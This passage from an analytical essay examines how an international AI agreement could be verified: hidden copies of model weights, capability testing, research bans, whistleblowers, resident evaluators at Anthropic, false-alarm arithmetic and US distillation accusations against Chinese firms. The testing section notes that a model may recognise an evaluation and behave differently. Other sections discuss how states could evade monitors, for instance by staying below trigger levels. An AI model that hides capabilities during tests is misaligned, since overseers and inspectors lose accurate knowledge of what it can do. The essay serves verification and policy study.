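Imports help inspectors because foreign suppliers keep their own records of what they sold. UNSCOM learned much about Al Hakam from what Iraq had bought abroad. A biological weapons plant keeps needing growth medium, so a secret programme keeps creating evidence. An AI model's weights do not wear out or need supplies, and a government that already has them may never need to buy anything that reveals what it uses them for.

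How often inspectors need to visit depends on how quickly a facility can be converted to forbidden work. If a plant needs two months to switch from animal feed to anthrax, a team that visits every month has a fair chance of seeing the conversion under way. No schedule of visits would catch someone who switches an AI model from permitted to forbidden work by typing a different request. Inspectors would have to monitor the model's use continuously, which would also expose its users' commercial and military secrets.

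Chips are the main exception to this bleak comparison. Model weights do nothing until they are run on chips, and running thousands of copies at once takes a large data centre, which a chip balance might reveal. But running a few copies takes far fewer chips, and some smaller models work on an ordinary home computer.

### Deleting weights in front of witnesses

Suppose two countries agree to give up every model with some dangerous capability. Each invites the other's inspectors to watch as technicians wipe the disks. The inspectors can confirm that those disks are now empty, but they still have to work out:

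copies remaining = copies ever made − copies deleted

UNSCOM could get its starting count of imported missiles from the supplier. No outside source can provide the number of copies ever made of an AI model, and the owner can make more the night before a witnessed deletion at almost no cost.

This repeats the problem of Iraq's unilateral destruction in 1991, and in one respect makes it worse. In Iraq, inspectors could at least dig up the remains later and count them. Even with witnesses, wiping a disk leaves no evidence about copies elsewhere. The ceremony also looks the same whether or not the country is cheating:

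P(country wipes its declared disks | it has a hidden copy) ≈ P(country wipes its declared disks | it has none)

A government that saw a 30 per cent chance of a hidden copy before a ceremony to delete an AI model should still see a 30 per cent chance afterwards. The ceremony might still be worth holding, because it would end open use of the model and leave fewer copies for thieves to steal. But for evidence about hidden copies, inspectors would have to look for people who knew of them or chips that could run them.

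Even an honest government might not know whether every copy of a model has been deleted. Aaron Scher of MIRI doubts that AI companies' security could withstand a well-resourced state (Scher, 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*). A country could delete every copy it knew of while a foreign intelligence service kept a stolen one. If a developer has already published a model's weights for anyone to download, an agreement between two governments cannot get them back.

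Good records would help, as they would have helped Iraq. From the day training ended, a company could record every copy of a model's weights in a log that nobody could alter without detection. Inspectors could then check the listed copies, but the log would not include copies held by a thief or a secret government project.

### Testing a model

Inspectors could instead ask to test the models a country keeps. A model that breaks a code during the test has that ability, but one that fails may have it too, because the testers may have prompted it badly or the model may have recognised the test and behaved differently. Scher writes that nobody can currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do. He would treat test results as a reason to investigate further, not as proof.

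A test also covers only one version of a model, and the owner can cheaply fine-tune the model the next day. Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the tested file, a short code calculated from its contents that would change if anyone altered the weights. They would have to test again to learn what the change did, and they could compare fingerprints only for files the owner let them see. Testers can try fine-tuning the model themselves, but they cannot try everything a later owner might. Daley points out that some models also gain new abilities without further training when given more computing power to work through a problem. An unchanged file could therefore do more next year than it did in the test.

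Scher also considers making chips run only models on an approved list. The nearest precedent is the software that film and music companies use to stop copying, which has a poor record. This method would work only on chips that inspectors already monitor.

### Restricting research

Chip limits become less effective as training methods improve, so some proposals would also ban research into better methods. Scher lists 28 ways to check or support such a ban but doesn't settle exactly which research it should cover. He considers violations by a government with a secret project, an established AI company, and a researcher or small group acting alone.

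For established companies, the methods resemble the monitoring system that UNSCOM built. Companies would declare themselves, register research plans in advance and keep records for inspectors. Full-time auditors could work on their premises, as regulators have done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. AI systems could check the companies' code and report to inspectors only whether it broke the rules, which would protect other secrets. Someone would still have to make sure that these systems read all the code and that nobody had tricked them.

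Secret projects worry Scher more. He judges AI research harder to find than past weapons programmes because data centres and chips are its only inputs with a notable physical presence, and research needs relatively few chips. He cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett of the methods behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations took less than the capacity of eight H100 chips to develop, or about 10²¹ FLOP in total. At the speed Scher's fellow researchers on hidden chips usually assume, eight H100s could perform 10²¹ FLOP in about two days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

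But many ideas that work in experiments on a few chips fail in a large model, so a secret team would eventually need more computing power to find out which of its ideas were worth keeping. It might use a large data centre that inspectors already monitor. Scher therefore proposes checking the code for training runs there for unfamiliar methods, much as UNSCOM watched key stages of missile production. The review would miss a government that had enough secret chips to avoid the monitored data centres.

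### Interviews and whistleblowers

Scher expects whistleblowers and traditional intelligence work to be the most effective ways to find secret projects. He estimates that tens of thousands of people, perhaps fewer, have the skills to advance the most capable AI systems, which would give inspectors a manageable number of people to consider.

Inspectors would interview these researchers about what they had done since the ban began. A researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct by the inspectors. But someone working on a secret government project is unlikely to describe it in front of a government official.

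Whistleblowers would need a secure and preferably anonymous way to report, protection from retaliation and a reason to take the risk. Iraq's security services killed Hussein Kamel after he went home. Scher models the reward on the American financial regulator's programme, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to the informant's family. A payment may be enough for someone reporting a company in a country with independent courts, but someone reporting a dictatorship would probably care more about asylum for their family.

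The number of people in a project affects the chance that one will talk. If each of *n* people has a chance *q* of reporting it, independently of the others, then:

P(at least one report) = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If each worker independently had a one in 1,000 chance of exposing a project (an invented figure), a project of 1,000 people would have a 63 per cent chance of exposure, and a project of 50 about 5 per cent. By the same calculation, a staff as large as that of Iraq's nuclear programme would almost certainly have exposed it, yet the programme stayed mostly hidden until 1991. Many workers probably did not know what they were building, and fear of the same security services kept the others quiet, so their decisions were not independent. A large staff helps inspectors only if its members understand the project and can safely report it.

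Scher expects that AI systems may do most AI research by the time any agreement takes effect. If so, human informants will also matter less. AI systems are easy to copy and harder to find than people. One advantage for inspectors, in his view, is that constantly monitoring an AI system raises fewer legal and moral objections than constantly monitoring an employee.

Other proposals depend on governments using powers they already have. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and that member cannot refuse. No member has ever demanded one. Scher would adapt this for AI, with an international judge to approve searches. He also wants leaders to declare publicly that joining a secret project is a serious offence, even if a superior orders it. This might encourage an honest official to come forward, but a leader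 who had ordered such a project could make the same declaration.

Scher guesses informally that a legal ban would cut work on the most advanced AI to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. That seems plausible for companies and investors who fear prosecution. The estimate doesn't help much in predicting the effect on a government that is breaking the ban itself, because that government would not prosecute its own researchers. Scher also warns that a government could use some of these methods for political repression, and he is unsure how easy a ban on research would be to verify.

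### What companies told governments about encryption

In 2026 governments learned about an important AI capability from the companies that had it. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to make public. Three days earlier, US agencies had warned that "American SI companies have disclosed discoveries" affecting cryptography in current use (SI stands for "Super Intelligence") (The Rupture Brief, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed*).

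Nobody could have discovered this capability by counting chips. The companies knew about it because they had tested for it and had experts who understood the results. A rule requiring developers to declare such findings could therefore give governments information they might not otherwise get.

The companies' disclosure was easier to obtain than a declaration under an arms control agreement would be. They were reporting to their own government, were not admitting a violation, and wanted people to replace the vulnerable systems. A country that hoped to read its rivals' messages would want them to keep using those systems. The same mathematical discovery can be used to repair a system or to break into it, so finding that a country had made the discovery would not show which use it intended.

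The public also cannot check much of the announcement. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They say they reported "promptly", but without the dates an outsider cannot tell how long they knew before reporting. The government's warnings were little help in judging the danger. The National Security Agency called the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information, while its joint statement with two other agencies found no immediate and widespread threat.

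Developers can prove that their AI systems have some capabilities. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. The cryptography blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK attack is extremely easy to check. Anyone can run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES result is harder to check because, even with a computer-checked proof, experts have to confirm that the theorem states the right thing.

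A country could therefore show others that its model can break a code by breaking one, but it has no similar way to show that a model cannot. Inspectors would have the same problem with declarations as they did in Iraq, where an admission could lead them to physical evidence but a truthful denial gave them nothing to examine.

Declarations also need a common form. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI companies do not make structured, standard claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or refute. Iraq's declarations at least gave inspectors a list to compare with what they found, whereas a statement like "Our model is not dangerous" contains no specific items to check. A company could instead declare which tests it ran, on which version of the model and with what result.

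### Evaluators inside Anthropic

An inspector who works inside a company can compare its public claims with its private evidence. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to its own employees'. The six METR staff members received company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

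Dmytro Syzov (2026), who covered the announcement for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require METR to remove information in narrow categories, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how Anthropic designs its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank regulators stationing inspectors inside the largest banks.

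METR had less freedom in earlier work. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although it removed nothing. Another METR team spent 11 weeks from August to October examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that team's report. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative.

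The team still found that Anthropic was closer to doubling the speed of its research than outsiders could have known. In August the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version of the same report, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). From the private figures, METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it left out how close the company was to a factor of two. American officials made a similar omission in 2002 when they dropped the agencies' doubts from the public version of the Iraq estimate.

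METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but METR thought the company had plausibly already crossed its own early-warning threshold. The evaluators' access did not remove all doubt about how fast the models were improving. METR's headline estimate was about twice as fast as before, but the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the tests.

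Readers outside the company have to take much of this on trust. In November the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026) replied for Anthropic in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that it could not give the committee the unredacted report because the information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

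Under an international agreement, that refusal would be a more serious problem. A British committee can judge METR by its reputation, but a rival government would probably want inspectors it had helped to choose. The company and its own government would then have even more reason to withhold model designs and training methods. The narrower redaction terms of October are a better template for such an agreement than the earlier ones, because both sides know in advance what inspectors may not publish. METR can also use its right to object to alert readers when a company uses the rules to hide something else.

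Resident evaluators can see only the organisation that let them in. METR's staff at Anthropic may learn a great deal about Anthropic's models, but they cannot find a stolen copy of the weights or an undeclared government laboratory.

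## Deciding when to accuse a state of breaking an AI agreement

Suppose inspectors find that a data centre uses far more power than its declared work requires. The owner may be hiding a forbidden training run, or the meter may be faulty. Someone has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to accuse a state of cheating.

### Why most alarms can be false

In an invented example, inspectors review 500 data centres, of which 5 are breaking the rules. Their test catches 90 per cent of breaches and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the sites that comply. On average it produces:

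5 × 0.90 = 4.5 true alarms

495 × 0.05 = 24.75 false alarms

The test produces about 29 alarms, of which only 15 per cent are true. It is fairly accurate, but complying sites outnumber violating ones by 99 to 1, so a small error rate among complying sites produces most of the alarms.

Inspectors can improve on this by running a second, independent test with the same error rates on the sites that the first one flagged.

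| Evidence against a site | Sites in breach | Complying sites | Chance that the site is in breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One alarm** | 4.5 | 24.75 | 15% |
| **Alarms from two independent tests** | 4.05 | 1.24 | 77% |
| **One alarm, reported twice by the same source** | 4.5 | 24.75 | 15% |

Repeating a report adds no new evidence, as with Curveball's claims. Requiring alarms from two tests also has a drawback, because inspectors then catch 81 per cent of breaches instead of 90.

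Different instruments can also give false alarms for the same reason. A data centre running an unusual but lawful job, such as a large weather model, might set off both a power meter and a device that samples network traffic. The probability of a violation after two alarms would then be less than 77 per cent.

Nobody would know in advance how many sites were in breach. If 50 were in breach instead of 5, two-thirds of the first alarms would be true. If none were, the test would still produce 25 alarms, and a government that already expected cheating could easily take them as confirmation.

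### Responding to unclear evidence

A 15 per cent chance of a breach warrants a closer look rather than an accusation. Baker and colleagues list five responses to ambiguous findings, in increasing order of severity.

Inspectors would start by asking the state to explain. A permanent commission of experts from both sides could handle such questions. The United States and Russia had one under START I, a treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), it met in private and helped settle their disputes over compliance.

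If the explanation did not satisfy them, inspectors would concentrate on the suspicious site or company. They would sample more of its chips, computing jobs and staff than they could at every site. The IAEA does something similar when it recounts all the nuclear material at a facility.

The next step would be more intrusive. A compliance test that normally reports only pass or fail could report more detail, and more people could read the confidential declarations. The company's own employees would read them first, and foreign inspectors would see the code only as a last resort.

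In an emergency, inspectors could demand that a state switch off some or all of its declared AI chips while they investigate. This would stop a violation on those chips but not one on hidden chips.

Finally, governments could impose partial penalties, or impose penalties only some of the time. Baker and colleagues suggest this to deter a state from splitting a large breach into small, ambiguous ones. But if governments imposed a penalty after every first alarm in the example, about five in six penalties would fall on sites that had done nothing wrong.

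The evidence needed for each step depends on what a mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability of a breach, *M* the loss that acting would prevent if the breach is real, and *F* the harm that acting would do if it is not. Acting is worthwhile when:

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or *p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

The figures below are invented and assume, for simplicity, that each step would prevent the same loss of 100.

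| Step | Harm if the state is innocent (*F*) | Probability of a breach needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Focused inspection** | 5 | 5% |
| **Temporary pause** | 50 | 33% |
| **Public accusation with penalties** | 150 | 60% |

With these numbers, one alarm justifies an inspection but not a pause. Two independent alarms justify all three steps.

Baker and colleagues use a price of $2 an hour for an H100 in another calculation, which gives a rough cost for a pause. At that price, pausing a site with 10,000 of these chips for 30 days would waste $14.4 million of computing. Pausing all 25 or so innocent sites after the first alarm would waste about $356 million, while waiting for the second test would cut this to about $18 million. The true costs would be higher, since customers would lose services they depend on.

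A state might refuse to cooperate at any stage. An agreement could treat refusal as a sign of a hidden breach, or only as a breach of procedure. The second is safer because inspectors can show that a state kept them out without having to guess what was inside.

### How much certainty is enough

Engineers can measure how often a test fails, but they cannot say how many failures a country should accept. Nancy Gallagher, who wrote a history of the politics of nuclear verification, argues that governments make this choice politically. In Daley's summary of her argument, technical evidence only narrows their options.

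Negotiations on a nuclear test ban included a dispute over "cavity decoupling", which means muffling the seismic signal of an underground explosion by setting it off inside a large enough cavity. The method could work, but nobody was sure how well it would work in a given kind of rock, or whether others would detect the digging. Opponents of a ban assumed conditions that favoured the cheat and treated any remaining chance of evasion as reason enough to reject a ban. Supporters stressed how hard the method was and what a country would risk if others caught it. Both sides had real technical arguments, but neither side's standard for an acceptable risk of evasion followed from the science alone.

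Negotiators on AI would face the same choice when deciding how large a secret training run inspectors must be able to detect, how reliably and how soon. In the example above, opponents could point to the one breach in ten that the test misses, and supporters could reply that a nine in ten chance of detection would deter most governments. Daley expects some objections to expose real weaknesses and others to be "masquerading as engineering requirements" when their purpose is to kill the agreement.

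Some standards are still less reasonable than others. Demanding proof that no breach exists would rule out any agreement, and the American and British governments came close to demanding such proof from Iraq in 2003.

To limit such disputes, Daley proposes that countries test verification methods together before they take up negotiating positions. They would agree on which kinds of cheating to simulate, disclose who paid for the tests, have others repeat them and publish the range of uncertainty in the results. An international group of scientists did similar work for two decades before countries agreed on a comprehensive nuclear test ban, but AI negotiators would need results much sooner.

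### Inspections that no government has to request

Even a government with good evidence may prefer to keep quiet, because an accusation can damage relations with the accused state and its allies. This may be one reason the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections have never been used. In their June 2026 Uppsala University proposal, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari argue that governments hold back when the suspected state has a powerful protector.

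One proposal would create an international organisation to monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing continuously. An unusual pattern of computing would automatically trigger an inspection, without any government having to accuse another. The proposal does not specify how sensitive these triggers should be.

That setting matters because repeated tests can produce many false alarms. If inspectors ran the test in the example once a month, it would produce about 300 false alarms a year at complying sites. An organisation could manage that many visits, since the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year. But continuous monitoring means testing far more often. A daily test with the same error rate would produce about 9,000 false alarms a year from the same 495 sites.

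To keep false alarms down to one a month, a daily test could wrongly flag a complying site only about once in 15,000 tries:

1 ÷ (495 sites × 30 days) = 1 ÷ 14,850

Inspectors could reach such a rate by reacting only to very large anomalies, but they would then miss smaller breaches. They could also wait for several days of suspicious readings, which would help with random errors but not with a lawful site that looks odd every day.

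Automatic triggers are therefore better suited to starting inspections than to making accusations. If inspectors routinely visited innocent sites, a visit would carry little stigma, and a government could not easily dismiss it as a rival's political move. A government could still refuse entry, and one that knew the trigger level could keep its secret work just below it. Governments would also argue over the level when they wrote the agreement, so they would still face Gallagher's political choice, only earlier.

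### Accusations of copying AI models

The United States made several public accusations against Chinese AI companies in 2026. The accusers relied on companies' terms of service and American export controls rather than an arms control agreement, but they had to solve many of the same evidence problems.

Most of the accusations concerned distillation, training one AI model on the outputs of another. Developers often distil their own models to make cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

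In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's AI laboratory had held nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude through 25,000 fake accounts (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). A Chinese industry expert replied that distillation was common and that the charge was meant to hold back China's progress (Chen and Zhang 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from Chen and Zhang's newspaper.

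A week after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, alleged that the company had distilled Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, and had obtained restricted Nvidia chips abroad. Chow (2026) pointed out in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3. Stan (2026) reported in *White House* that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the White House's account.

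A Moonshot employee replied that Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 had come out on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a new model in 15 days (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). The dates make it very unlikely that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable's public outputs, but they do not rule out earlier access or the use of some public outputs to fine-tune a nearly finished model.

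On 8 September, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), formally accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation in a joint advisory. They stated that Moonshot had used "significant" Fable data to train K3, and judged that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the companies' campaigns.

The agencies wrote that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, and Anthropic did not release Sonnet 4.5 until that September, months after the first version of R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, and the error does not disprove the wider charge, but it shows why an accused state should be able to examine the details.

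China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the next day, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry spent much of its reply defending distillation as normal practice, and said some American companies had distilled Chinese models. It threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, but also offered talks.

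On 10 September 2026 Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*. Its overview mentions one case of illicit distillation involving a model of Fable's class or the related Mythos class, but does not name the laboratory. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and more than 23 million to Moonshot between May and July.

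By late October the evidence was stronger for some of the claims than for others.

| Claim | Public support | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| **Chinese companies questioned Claude on a very large scale through disguised accounts** | Anthropic's counts of accounts and exchanges | How reliably Anthropic traced the accounts, since it holds the logs |
| **Moonshot used Fable's outputs to train K3** | The agencies' statement, and Anthropic's mention of a case involving a model of that class or a related one | How much data Moonshot used, and at what stage |
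| **Distillation is the core of these companies' AI development** | The size of the campaigns | How much the data improved their models |
| **The Chinese government knew** | The agencies' judgement that this was likely | Which officials knew, and whether they approved |

The accusers were also not fully independent of one another. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with the authorities where appropriate, so some of the agencies' evidence may have come from the company. Counting Anthropic, the White House and three agencies as five separate sources could therefore mean counting the same server logs several times. However, the agencies also described campaigns against other American developers, and may have had secret sources of their own.

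The last row of the table would be especially important for an AI agreement, because the agreement would bind states, not companies. Accusers would have to show that a government had ordered a breach, tolerated it or failed to enforce its own rules, and each of these would call for a different response.

Anthropic could protect its models without settling any of this. According to EconoTimes, the company said in October that new safeguards had reduced the data distillers could collect by 90 to 99 per cent while blocking fewer than 0.1 per cent of harmless requests. Wrongly blocking a harmless request does little damage, so the company could act on much weaker evidence than a government would need for sanctions.

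### Weighing the two errors when time is short

A missed violation can leave the countries that keep an agreement at a disadvantage for years. Wasil and colleagues describe how the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons after joining the convention that banned them, and how other countries learned of this from defectors. An AI model trained in secret might give its owner an advantage sooner, and the owner could copy it before anyone objected.

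Unlike the accusation against Iraq, a false accusation against the United States or China would probably not lead to an invasion, because both have nuclear weapons. But it could still end the agreement and the inspections that might have corrected the mistake.

Inspections can end after an accusation, even a justified one. In January 2023 the United States formally accused Russia of violating New START, a nuclear arms treaty, by refusing inspections and failing to meet in the treaty's commission. Russia suspended its participation the next month. It gave Western support for Ukraine as the main reason and had already stopped inspections in August 2022, so the accusation may have made little difference. Both countries said they would keep to the treaty's limits on weapons, but it became harder for either to check that the other was doing so.

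Because AI progresses quickly, waiting for better evidence is harder than it was in March 2003, when the IAEA wanted up to three more months in Iraq. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, so three months would be between an eighth and half of a cycle.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a forbidden training run takes five months and inspectors check each site once a month. They may not see the first sign until the end of the first month. The second test and the state's explanation might then take another month, the focused inspection a third, and the political decision a fourth. That would leave governments one month to stop the run. If inspectors check once every three months, the model could be finished before governments decide.

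Inspectors can check more often, at roughly proportional cost. But Baker and colleagues point out that saving a few hours on a test matters little if clarification and political debate take days. Governments could save more time by agreeing on their responses in advance. Daley suggests consequences that increase in steps, from adding inspections to suspending access to each other's markets.

A temporary pause would also give inspectors time to keep checking while the suspected run was stopped. At one site, this might be a reasonable way to avoid both errors, but pausing a whole country's AI computing would cost far more. At $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent, a 30-day pause would cost China about $1.6 billion in lost computing and the five American companies that own most of the world's AI chips about $20 billion, so the United States would have more to lose from a false alarm.
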